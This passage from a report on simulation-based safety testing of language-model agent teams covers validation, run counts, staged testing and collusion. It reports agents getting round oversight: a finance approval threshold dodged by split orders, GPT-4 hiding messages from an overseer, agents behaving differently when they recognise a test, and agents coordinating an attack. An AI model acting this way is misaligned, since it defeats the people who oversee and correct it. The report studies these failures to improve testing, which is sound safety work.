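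A proxy in a mixed group must also react to artificial partners as people do. The students who assumed that agents had contributed less than people were relying on their beliefs about machines. Data from all-human groups don't capture such beliefs, which may well change as people get used to working with agents. An agent's advantage with simulated people can also shrink with real people, as it did in Overcooked. Researchers who use a proxy to develop an agent will therefore need to repeat at least some of their tests with people, probably more than once.

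## What a simulation result can and cannot establish

Language models are uncertain substitutes for people, but a company that plans to deploy a team of language-model agents can run the simulation with those same agents, so it does not have to ask whether the simulated participants resemble the real ones. Their surroundings are still artificial, though, and a small change to a prompt or a model can turn them into different agents without anyone noticing.

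### What simulation makes possible

A simulated disaster harms nobody, so an experimenter can let a team fail as often as necessary. The program also records every action and message, which is rarely possible with a human team, though it doesn't record why an agent acted. Both advantages hold for any agents in the simulation.

Experimenters can also run the same task hundreds of times with agents that don't remember earlier attempts, whereas a human team can be surprised by an emergency only once. They can change one factor, such as the model used by one agent, and keep everything else the same. They can also save a run just before a decision, change one detail and continue, as Park and colleagues did when they deleted the uninformed members' messages and asked for a new decision. A rule-based program that reuses the same random numbers will repeat itself exactly up to the change, but a language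 model may reply differently to an identical prompt. Experimenters using language models therefore have to continue many times from each version of the saved state and compare the averages.

Repeated runs, controlled changes and replays show how often the simulated agents fail and what makes them fail. These findings apply to deployed agents only if they are the same as the simulated ones. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) point out that anyone who rewords a prompt or adds a software tool is effectively testing a different agent. Scripted agents can still show that the rules of a task allow a failure, but not how often language models would fail that way.

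### Verification, calibration and validation

Verification means checking that the code does what its author meant, usually by running cases with known answers. In the collective-risk game, for example, six agents that each pay 2 units in each of the ten rounds must end with 120 in the pool. Code can run without errors and still be wrong for its purpose, like the script in Huynh and colleagues' experiment that should copy the group but always pays 2.

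Calibration means choosing a model's adjustable numbers so that its output fits some data. Suppose a modeller wants rule-based players to match the students in the 2008 experiment, where five of ten groups reached the target at 90% risk. The simulated players pay 2 units a round, but each has some probability of skipping the last payment. Setting that probability to 11% reproduces the observed success rate, because all six players must make the last payment and 0.89⁶ is about 0.50.

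Validation means checking the model's predictions against data the modeller did not use to build it. The match with the 2008 groups at 90% risk is no evidence for the model, because the modeller picked 11% to produce that match. A fair test is to leave the simulated players unchanged and predict the groups at 50% risk. These players ignore the risk, so the model again predicts five successes in ten. Only one of the ten real groups succeeded, and if the model were right, a result that low would occur about 1% of the time.

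Lim and colleagues put their personality simulation to this kind of test by comparing it with student teams, and it partly passed. Comparing the simulated reactor crews with the historical record was not such a test, because a moderator had already steered the crews towards that record.

### Different mechanisms, same pattern

A model may fit the data for the wrong reason. A success rate of 50% could arise because each of the six players in a group skips the last payment 11% of the time. It could also arise because a discouraging message early in the game makes all six players give up in half of the groups, while everyone pays in full in the other half. The success rate alone can't show which happened.

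The difference matters for preventing failures. If one player pays 2 units extra, a group can still succeed if one payment is skipped. This raises the success rate from 50% to 87% when players skip independently, but leaves it at 50% when discouragement is shared, because a group in which everybody gives up falls short by far more than 2 units. A modeller could therefore separate the two explanations by testing the extra payment or by checking a second pattern in the original data, such as how far the failed groups fell short.

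In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in simulated social networks. Like-minded agents might form clusters in every run, but with different agents in each cluster each time. The clustering would then be stable but the process behind it would not, so a researcher could not use the simulation to explain why clusters form.

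### Sensitivity analysis and replication

A sensitivity analysis changes a model's assumptions to find out which ones the result depends on. Some dependence is harmless. For example, if agents form clusters only when they start out mostly connected to others who agree with them, the result is still about clusters, but it applies only to networks that start that way. If clusters appear only when the prompt uses bullet points, however, the result is about the software. Ye and colleagues recommend deciding which changes are part of the phenomenon before running the tests.

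Two versions of a paper by Ye, Cao and colleagues show why such analyses need repeating. In the May version, showing each GPT-5.2 agent ten posts instead of five strengthened the clustering, while the probability that an agent was active in a round made no significant difference. In the October version, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), the probability of being active made a significant difference for GPT-5.2 and the number of posts did not. Both versions describe 100 agents and 15 rounds, but other details of the set-up may have changed. Either way, a reader of only one version would have been misled about which settings to worry about.

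Independent replication is a stronger test, because a different team rebuilds the model from its published description. Modellers distinguish three degrees of agreement between the two versions: identical numbers, results with the same statistical distribution, or only the same relationship, such as groups contributing more when the risk is higher. Identical numbers are usually impossible to get with language models, so the other two are the realistic standards.

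Other researchers can replicate a simulation only if its description is complete. *The ODD protocol for describing agent-based and other simulation models* (Grimm, Railsback and colleagues, 2020) sets out a standard format for these descriptions. ODD stands for overview, design concepts and details. The overview states the model's purpose, the patterns it should reproduce, the agents and their variables, and the order of events. The design concepts include what agents sense and how chance enters. The details specify the starting state, any input data and every sub-model. A supplement, *Describing simulation experiments* (Grimm, 2020), recommends a further section on calibration, experiments and analysis, because even a full description of a model leaves out what the researchers did with it. For language-model agents, that section should also give the complete prompts, the exact model version,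 the sampling settings and the dates of the runs.

### Threats specific to language models

The wording of a prompt can affect a result more than the factor under study. In Ye and colleagues' October study, two copies of a model play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, both with the persona of a strategic player who wants the highest payoff. GPT-5.2 agents cooperate 98.2% of the time when the persona is written as plain prose and 23.0% of the time when it is written as a descriptive list. The study tested three formats, with 30 games each, and these two differed the most.

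| Model | Largest change in cooperation, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.7 |

Interaction made three of the four models more sensitive to prompt wording. Switching the prompt from prose to a list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average when it played against fixed strategies, and by 75 when it played a copy of itself. This is probably because each player's defections give the other a reason to defect. DeepSeek became slightly less sensitive, so testing how one agent reacts to a rewording does not reliably predict how a group will react. A minor rewording also sharply reduced Grok's payments in the collective-risk game.

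Familiarity with published games is harder to measure. The prisoner's dilemma in Ye and colleagues' study uses the textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which will have appeared many times in a model's training data. The evidence that such familiarity affects play is mostly indirect. In the 2026 pilot runs by Xiao and colleagues, simulated crews without hidden corrections diagnosed two famous reactor accidents earlier than the real crews had. This could be because the model's training data described how the accidents ended, or because the model is good at diagnosis. In Huynh and colleagues' experiment, agents still made most of their zero-risk payments after the climate vocabulary was removed. This suggests that recall of the climate story doesn't explain most of those payments, though recall of the game itself still could. A more direct test would keep a famous game's name and story but change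 the payoffs so that the textbook answer is wrong.

An agent may also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently from how it would in real use. Simulations contain many clues, such as invented company names and round numbers. The effect of this recognition is hard to isolate. In Huynh and colleagues' study, Claude Haiku almost stopped paying at zero risk when a paragraph in its prompt stated a goal and announced a paid experiment. The goal is the more likely cause, but no condition separated the two. A researcher could measure the effect of the announcement by including it without the goal. But an agent might suspect a test without being told, so comparing simulated runs with records of real use would be stronger evidence.

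Finally, the model itself may change, because developers withdraw the models they host or update them, sometimes under the same name. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, compared agents that had talked to one another with agents that had not. For DeepSeek, they ran the first condition under the identifier "deepseek-chat" and the second under "deepseek-v4-flash", and did not record the exact revisions. Some of the difference between the conditions could therefore come from a difference between models. Their main results come from a version of Qwen3 that they ran on their own hardware, so those results don't have this weakness. Keeping a copy of the model is the most dependable protection, but it isn't possible with models that developers offer only as a service.

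### A faulty measurement: Agent Mars

All the precautions so far are wasted if the simulation measures the wrong thing. Wang (2026), in *Agent Mars*, simulates a Mars base with 93 agents, of which 71 play human roles and 22 control equipment. They respond to 13 scenarios, including a dust storm, a cabin leak and an outbreak of disease. Wang ran each configuration 20 times and summarised the results in a performance index from 0 to 1. With the default settings it equals

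0.4 × 20/(T + 20) + 0.2 × 50/(M + 50) + 0.25 × 3/(F + 3) + 0.15 × 5/(S + 5),

where T is the running time in seconds, M the number of messages, F the number of failures and S the number of times a backup took over a piece of equipment.

Time (T) has the largest weight, so the index can score a fast team that fails above a slower one that doesn't. Suppose two runs have the same number of messages and handovers, but one takes 20 seconds with one failure and the other takes 60 seconds with none. The fast run scores about 0.04 higher. T also measures how long the computer took, including network delays, not how long the crew would need on Mars.

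In the published results for the emergency scenario, giving agents a shared memory cut failures from 0.60 to 0.10 per run but raised the index only from 0.51 to 0.52. In the science scenario, new rules for who leads and who may talk to whom halved the running time and raised the index from 0.67 to 0.74, without changing the failure count. Wang acknowledges that the index does not directly score risk. A designer who used it to choose between teams would mostly be selecting for speed.

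The failure count adds up equipment that nobody can control, broken safety rules and missing parts of the final plan, so bypassing an airlock's safety lock counts the same as leaving out a section on monitoring. The article reports an average of 0.01 failures for many scenarios, but whole-number counts over 20 runs can't average between 0 and 0.05. Going by the article's stated defaults, two of its tables include the same configuration of the daily-operations scenario, but with average times of 220 and 188 seconds. That 32-second gap is larger than the 28 seconds that direct communication between departments appeared to save.

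The simulation's failure logs could still be informative, but a researcher should read them by type of failure before trusting any index built on them. When a language model does the scoring, Reid and colleagues advise checking a sample of its judgements against human ones, and repeating the check whenever the task or the models change.

### How many runs a rare failure needs

A team with a true success rate of s has a probability of s¹⁰ of succeeding in all of ten independent games. At s = 0.69, this is about 2.5%, the usual cut-off for one end of a 95% interval. Ten successes in ten games are therefore compatible with a team that fails almost a third of the time.

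Safety testing is usually concerned with how high the failure rate could be, so it makes sense to put the whole 5% allowance for error at the upper end. If the failure rate is f, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n. The last column of the table shows a tester's chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs.

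| Runs, none with a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 failure at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1% |
| 20 | 14% | 2% |
| 100 | 3% | 10% |
| 300 | 1% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |

Three thousand runs without a failure therefore put an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate. With the stricter cut-off behind the 69% figure, the bound is 1 in 813. Whether that is low enough depends on the use. A team that handles 10,000 tasks a day could still fail about ten times a day. Showing that a safeguard helps takes even more runs. An experimenter needs about 47,000 runs with the safeguard and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000.

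The calculation assumes independent runs, and agents that interact within a run don't count separately. Zheng and colleagues tested how interaction affects copies of one model by having eight copies of Qwen3 talk about a budget for 30 rounds and fill in a short personality questionnaire before and after. Their answers shifted about 0.18 points per trait more than those of copies that received the same briefings but didn't talk. Writing alone at similar length produced roughly three-quarters of this extra shift, and the remaining difference between talking and writing alone could be chance. The study is therefore weaker evidence about social interaction than its title suggests. Zheng and colleagues are still right to recommend counting each run once, and Huynh and colleagues also count this way.

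Treating agents in the same run as independent can overstate the evidence. By a standard formula, m agents whose results have a correlation of r carry as much information as m/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent agents. Eight agents with a correlation of 0.5 therefore carry only as much information as about 1.8 independent agents.

More runs can't reveal a failure whose trigger never occurs in the simulation. Suppose two sensors disagree in one task in 10,000, and a team fails half of those tasks. The overall failure rate is 1 in 20,000, so 3,000 ordinary runs would most likely include no failures. A tester who makes the sensors disagree in 30 runs will see about 15. Reid and colleagues recommend deliberately stressing the system this way to find rare failures. To turn the result into an overall rate, though, the tester has to know how often sensors disagree in practice, and can't learn that from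 the simulation.

### From "it can happen" to "it will happen this often"

The same set of runs can be strong evidence for one claim and almost none for another. The table ranks four claims from easiest to hardest to support.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This failure can happen | One run, with the log and code checked |
| This factor causes it here | Repeated runs that differ only in that factor, and the same result after harmless rewordings |
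| This factor causes it elsewhere too | The same effect with other tasks, prompts and models, preferably from another team |
| It will happen this often in use | The agents as deployed, a realistic mix of situations, and predictions that match records of use |

The single log in which Qwen skipped the last payment is enough to show that one missed payment can cause a group that was on schedule to fail. Comparing groups with and without Qwen supports a causal claim about the effect of including Qwen under that prompt. But the success rate of 11 in 30 does not predict how any real system would perform, because nobody will deploy these agents to play this game.

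Ye and colleagues propose a similar ranking, from exploring possibilities to explaining mechanisms to advising on policy. They ask even exploratory studies to show that a result doesn't depend on a single prompt, random seed or model. This requirement is sensible for a simulation of human society, where the prompt is only a means of imitating people, but it is too strict for a safety test. If a company's agents cause a disaster under the exact prompt the company plans to use, the failure is real, even if every other wording would have prevented it.

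Forecasting rates is the weakest use of language-model simulations at present. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) argues that precise predictions go beyond what current methods can guarantee, and that exploration is easier to defend. For those who need a number anyway, Reid and colleagues suggest a rough correction, multiplying the failure rate in simulation by a safety factor that is larger the less the simulation resembles real use. This doesn't work for a team that has observed no failures, because any multiple of zero is zero. Multiplying the upper bound on the failure rate would be safer. After 3,000 clean runs, that bound is about 0.1%, so a factor of 10 would give a planning figure of 1%.

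### Testing in stages

No simulation can establish how often agents will fail in use, so Reid and colleagues propose four stages of testing in which agents gradually gain the ability to do real damage. An invented retailer in their report makes the stages easier to follow. Its stock agent keeps products available, while its finance agent limits the cash tied up in unsold goods. When the finance agent requires approval for orders above $10,000, the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999.

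1. *Simulation and probing.* The agents face simplified problems. For the retailer, a few products and made-up demand might be enough to show the two agents working against each other.
2. *Sandboxed testing.* The constraints are realistic, but nothing leaves the test system. The agents could use a copy of the ordering software, which would show whether it lets split orders through.
3. *Pilot.* The agents do real work on a small scale, perhaps for one shop, with extra safety controls and closer human supervision.
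4. *Full deployment with monitoring.* The company watches for the failures it knows about and gives staff a way to report new ones.

If the results of one stage conflict with those of the previous stage, the company should find out why before continuing. Reid and colleagues set no pass marks, because the acceptable level of risk depends on the organisation and the use. They also warn that close supervision in a pilot can hide coordination problems. For example, a buyer who checks every order would stop the split purchases, and the company might wrongly conclude that the agents work well together.

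A more realistic simulation is not always a better substitute for a pilot. Added detail makes a simulation look more like real operations in general, but also makes its many settings harder to match to a particular company. A pilot provides the data for matching them and can replace a guessed safety factor with a measured one. If the simulation predicted failures in 2% of tasks and the pilot has 6 in its first 100, the best estimate of the factor is 3. With so few tasks, the 95% interval for the pilot's failure rate runs from 2% to 13%, so the true factor could be anywhere from about 1 to 6.

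## How simulation informs multi-agent safety research

Staged testing can still miss a failure that nobody thought to look for. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though they will soon interact with one another. It sorts the resulting failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, depending on whether the agents share a goal and whether anyone wants them to cooperate. A simulation can reveal each type only if it includes the conditions that produce it.

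### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but fail to act together to achieve it. Hammond and colleagues count a goal as shared only if the agents win or lose as a team, so two players who both want the same prize don't share one. To reveal miscoordination, a simulation needs a joint payoff, more than one good way to earn it, and agents that may have settled on different ways. Copies of one agent often settle on the same way, so self-play can hide the problem, as it did in Overcooked.

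Conflict happens when agents with different but partly compatible goals end up with one outcome when another would have made at least one of them better off and none worse off. This broad definition covers wars and overused forests. It also covers six Gemini agents that each pay 20 units at 10% risk, since all six would have earned more on average if nobody had paid. A simulation of conflict needs separate payoffs, a way to gain at the others' expense, and a known best joint outcome for comparison.

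Collusion is cooperation that harms somebody outside the group. A simulation meant to detect collusion therefore has to include a victim, such as a customer or an overseer, along with a way for the agents to coordinate and a measure of how they would act if they were competing. The collective-risk game has no victim outside the group, so it cannot reveal collusion.

Hammond and colleagues cite the German petrol market, where many stations began adopting pricing programs that adjust to their surroundings in 2017. In markets with two competing stations, adoption raised profit margins by 28%. They consider this strong evidence that the programs had learned to collude, but price records alone don't show how the programs arrived at their prices. In a simulated market, a researcher could replace one program with a version that ignores its rival's prices and see whether the margin falls.

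Agents might also collude through hidden messages. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 got a secret message past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5. The researchers had told the models to hide a message, so these figures don't measure how likely models are to try this unprompted.

### Failures that tests of single agents miss

Hammond and colleagues also ran a driving simulation with two versions of GPT-3.5. They trained one to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and the other to pull over to the left, following an Indian convention. Together, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. The researchers chose opposite rules on purpose, so the failure rate doesn't indicate how often agents would fail in real traffic. But the result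 shows why testing each agent separately is not enough, since each trained model would have passed a test of its own country's rules.

The evidence from GovSim is more mixed. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced this simulation, in which five agents share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately choose how much to catch, see what everyone took, and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, so the group can catch 50 tons a month, or 10 each, indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses. A run lasts at most 12 months. Two other versions use the same mathematics but replace the lake with a pasture or a polluted river.

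GPT-4o did best of the 15 models tested. Its groups sustained the resource for the full 12 months in 8 of 15 runs, while most models' groups never did. When Piatti and colleagues asked a single agent running each model for a sustainable catch, the models' accuracy explained 92% of the variation in how long their groups survived. But most models' groups lasted only a month or two, so this correlation mainly separates a few capable models from the rest.

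Mixed groups can reveal differences between models that all do well with copies of themselves. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) reran the fishing version, using three runs per condition to compare with the original. Groups of GPT-4-turbo and groups of DeepSeek-V3 both survived all 12 months and caught almost exactly the sustainable maximum. The researchers then added GPT-4o-mini, whose own groups emptied the lake in the first month.

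| Group | Share of runs lasting 12 months | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| Five GPT-4-turbo | All | 12 |
| Four GPT-4-turbo, one GPT-4o-mini | None | 3.7 |
| Five DeepSeek-V3 | All | 12 |
| Four DeepSeek-V3, one GPT-4o-mini | All | 12 |
| Three DeepSeek-V3, two GPT-4o-mini | One third | 6.3 |
| Two DeepSeek-V3, three GPT-4o-mini | None | 1.0 |

An agreement to limit catches can fail if it comes after one agent has overfished. In one conversation, a GPT-4o-mini agent that had caught 20 tons in the first month agreed to take only 10 from then on. If the other four agents caught 10 tons each in the first month, the group took 60 tons, and the lake would start the second month with 80. If all five then caught 10 tons a month, the lake would start the third month with 60 tons and the fourth with 20, and the fourth month's catch would empty it. To keep the stock steady after the first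 month, each agent would have to take no more than 8 tons a month.

This fits the GPT-4-turbo groups' average of 3.7 months, though an average can't confirm the explanation. Curvo and colleagues report that the stronger models sometimes caught less than the sustainable amount to prevent a collapse. Presumably the DeepSeek agents did this early enough.

### Comparing remedies under identical conditions

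A researcher can also test a possible remedy by rerunning a failed simulation with only that change. This is less common than it should be. *M3-BENCH* (2026) compares itself with seven earlier benchmarks for language-model agents and finds that none uses paired controls or lets the tester switch off communication.

Piatti and colleagues switched off conversation between agents in GovSim for the four models whose groups had survived in more than a tenth of runs, and overuse of the resource rose by about 22%. Talking can't save every group, because the agents first talk after the first harvest, which is too late if they have already emptied the lake.

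The other remedy they tested was a sentence based on universalisation, the moral principle of asking "What if everybody did that?" The sentence told each agent that the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. Groups given this sentence survived four months longer on average. Curvo and colleagues also found large improvements, but not for every model. The table gives the total catch as a percentage of the most a group could sustainably take in 12 months.

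| Model | Months survived, standard prompt | Months survived, extra sentence | Catch, standard prompt | Catch, extra sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 1 | 1 | 27% | 17% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 6.7 | 23% | 43% |
| Llama-3-70B | 2 | 12 | 19% | 62% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 | 17% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 | 59% | 97% |

Piatti and colleagues suggest that the sentence works by making agents consider the long-term effects of their choices. A simpler explanation is that it gives them the sustainable limit, which many models struggle to work out. The GPT-4o result supports the simpler explanation. GPT-4o groups had been catching too little, and knowing the exact limit could lead them to catch more, but a warning about overfishing would be unlikely to. A prompt that gave only the limit would help distinguish the two explanations.

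Changing the story had an even larger effect on some models. Curvo and colleagues kept the same mathematical structure but replaced the fishery with a shared house where rubbish builds up and the agents must give something up to remove it. Groups of GPT-4o-mini now lasted all 12 months without the extra sentence. So did groups of Llama-2-13B, which the sentence had not helped at all. A researcher who tested only the rubbish version might have concluded that neither model needed the extra sentence.

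### When agents can punish one another

People often sustain cooperation by punishing free-riders. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models do the same. Seven agents play 15 rounds. In each round, an agent has 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a pool, which grows by 60% and is then shared equally. It also has another 20 tokens, which it can spend on rewarding or punishing other agents if it has joined a group that allows this. Each token spent on a reward adds one token to the recipient's payoff, while each token spent on a punishment takes three from the target's.

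If nobody contributes or punishes, each agent ends the round with 40 tokens. Every token contributed adds 0.6 to the total, and rewards only move tokens between agents. An average contribution of c should therefore produce an average payoff of 40 + 0.6c. The last column gives any shortfall, which is the cost of punishment.

| Model | Average contribution | Average payoff | Lost to punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
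| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 46.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 | 0.2 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 | 3.4 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 9.3 | 43.7 | 1.9 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 41.5 | 5.2 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 37.0 | 10.6 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason at length are worse at cooperating. These models did contribute less than the four conventional ones, but the two groups also differ in other ways. Comparing o3-mini at its three reasoning-effort settings is cleaner. With more reasoning effort, agents contributed *more*, but they lost so much to punishment that they earned less than if nobody had contributed or punished.

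Punishment is not always this destructive. In the human experiment on which the game is based, people punished more often than they rewarded and still contributed 18.3 tokens on average. The study also does not show whether the option to punish helped or harmed the models overall, because they had it in every game. These models are all old now, so newer ones may well use punishment differently.

### Fear, chat and like-minded training partners

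In *Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Threats in Mixed-Motive Societies*, Kretchmer and Crandall tested three remedies against a group that works together to steal from everyone else. Ten players start with a popularity of 100, which represents wealth and power. In each of 30 rounds, they can keep their tokens for defence, give them to other players to raise the recipients' popularity, or use them to steal popularity. Two of the ten are scripted thieves that always attack the weakest player who isn't a thief.

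The other eight follow rules whose parameters evolved over 200 generations. Some can assess threats with a "fear" score based on a group's past attacks, size and growth, and on other agents' expressions of fear. Some can send chat messages, such as accusations and announcements of planned attacks. The third remedy changes the agents' training partners, which can be a random selection from the evolving population, copies with the same parameters, or a mixture of the two. The table gives the agents' average final popularity.

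| Training partners | Added abilities | In games with two thieves | In games without thieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 81 | 123 |
| Random | Fear and chat | 96 | 143 |
| Identical | None | 149 | 283 |
| Identical | Chat | 181 | 265 |
| Identical | Fear | 147 | 243 |
| Identical | Fear and chat | 176 | 255 |

Training with identical partners made by far the largest difference. Chat helped these agents against the thieves but slightly lowered their popularity when there were no thieves. Fear alone made no significant difference against the thieves. Every version eliminated at least 93% of the thieves, so counting only defeated thieves would have made all the versions look successful. The agents trained with random partners defeated them by hoarding around three-quarters of their tokens or more, which left everyone poorer.

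A remedy that strengthens cooperation among some members of a group can harm the rest. In games without thieves, Kretchmer and Crandall also mixed five of their agents with five that imitate human play. When the agents with identical training partners could chat, their average popularity rose from 200 to 230, but the average for the human-like agents, which lack the chat system, fell from 321 to 244. The average across all ten players fell from 261 to 237. Some of the harm to the human-like agents may have been self-defence by the others, because the human-like agents sometimes became powerful and wiped them out.

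The thieves also used the same strategy in training and testing. The agents had more trouble with the powerful human-like players, which they had not met in training. The experiment is therefore good evidence about defending against known threats, but much weaker evidence about defending against unfamiliar ones.

### Testing with varied partners before release

A developer can't know every agent its model will meet, but it can test the model with several kinds. The Concordia contest did this using what Smith and colleagues call resident and visitor scenarios. In resident scenarios, copies of the agent under test form the majority and a few outsiders join them, which can show whether cooperation survives the arrival of a free-rider. In visitor scenarios, the agent joins a majority of others, which can show whether it recognises and adopts a group's existing habits.

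The outsiders followed strategies based on common human behaviour, such as unconditional generosity, stubbornness and cooperating only if others do. Entrants could practise on public scenarios, but the organisers ranked their agents on new ones and then had the best five play one another. Agents had moderate success in negotiations but struggled to persuade others or enforce norms.

Smith and colleagues score an agent by the share of players that end up cooperating. This makes sense in their scenarios, which they design so that cooperation benefits the agent. In the collective-risk game at 10% risk, the same score would reward groups for wasting their money.

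In one GovSim test, a fifth agent joined four GPT-4o agents after three months with instructions to maximise its own profit. The number of runs that lasted 12 months fell from 8 to 5 out of 15, a difference small enough to be chance. The newcomer also didn't know the group's history, so the test can't separate the effect of greed from that of ignorance. Repeating the test with a newcomer that had the same selfish goal but knew the history would have helped separate them.

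### A test protocol

These experiments, together with those on the collective-risk game, suggest a practical set of tests for a team of agents before release.

1. *Vary the stakes.* Include a condition in which failure costs nothing, one in which preventing it isn't worth the effort, one near the break-even point and one in which failure is very costly. In the collective-risk game, these could be risks of 0%, 10%, 50% and 90%. An agent that acts the same in all four may not be responding to the stakes.
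2. *Replace one member at a time.* Try each position in the team and each model that might fill it, including older versions of the same model. Keep the other members fixed. Positions matter, as the mixed teams in ALEM showed.
3. *Include scripted partners.* Use one that does nothing, one that does exactly its share, one that does too much and one that stops just before the end. If a script should react to the agents, check that it does.
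4. *Report group welfare beside individual payoff.* Compare both with the best possible result and with the result of doing nothing. Individual payoffs matter even if the group does well, because users who copy the highest earner may spread an agent that harms its group.
5. *Measure the margin before failure.* Remove a little of one member's contribution, or add a little to its demands, and increase the amount until the group fails.

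The fishery shows why a perfect score can be misleading without the last step. Suppose each agent plans to catch exactly 10 tons a month, and one catches an extra ton in the first month. If nobody adjusts, the shortfall doubles every month, and the group empties the lake in month 7. If the agents plan to catch 9 tons each, the group can survive one agent taking 10 extra tons in one month. This margin reduces the planned catch by a tenth. Real agents may adjust, as the DeepSeek groups apparently did, so a tester should measure the margin with the agents running as well as calculating it.

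With four levels of stakes, six positions and two replacement models, the second step requires 48 conditions. Running each condition 20 times takes 960 games, which is feasible for a short game but enough to find only fairly common failures. Testers can then rerun the conditions that produced failures, both with and without a remedy, and with the prompt reworded. They could also test newer proposals this way, such as the elected leaders that *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) introduces into groups that share a resource.

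The developer needs to repeat the tests whenever it changes the model. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) finds that levels of cooperation differ markedly between model families, and that group behaviour differs even between related versions whose alignment had been altered. Reid and colleagues also recommend adding faults to the tests, such as contradictory instructions, tools that stop working and a malfunctioning team member. They suggest that testers be independent of the development team, or at least have incentives to find real problems, because developers have deadlines.

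### Do stylised games say anything about real agents?

A deployed agent may read long documents, use software tools and work for weeks, while a player in most of these games picks a number. Reid and colleagues list several reasons why results from the games may not apply to deployed agents. An agent that chooses from a short list of moves gets no practice at deciding when to use a tool. A short game may end before agents have adapted to one another. An agent's values may also be too unstable for its choices in one setting to predict its choices in another, so an agent that acts greedily in a simple game may not do so in a complex negotiation.

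The GovSim results strengthen this objection. If changing the scenario from fish to rubbish is enough to keep a group of GPT-4o-mini agents from failing, neither version is a reliable guide to how the same agents would share a company's budget.

Games with fixed moves, such as choosing how many fish to catch, also rule out any behaviour the designer did not think of. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI test had coordinated an attack on the company Hugging Face, which shows that agents can work together in ways their designers did not intend.

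The main reply is that games can isolate causes. In a deployed system, the model, the partners, the tools and the workload may all change in the same week, so the log of a failure usually fits several explanations. In a game, a researcher can vary each of these separately. Even the comparison between fish and rubbish depends on this control, because the difference in results could be attributed to the story only if the mathematics was the same.

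Some conclusions require very little realism in the simulation. For example, a counterexample in one game is enough to disprove the general claim that a model that cooperates well with copies of itself will cooperate well with other models.

This reply justifies using games to decide what to test, but not to approve a remedy. A prompt that saves a simulated lake might not help a team of purchasing agents. If replacing one member causes a group to fail in a game, the company should try the same replacement in a sandbox with its real agents and their tools. If the failure doesn't recur there, the company still needs to find out what prevented it, because a later update could remove that protection.
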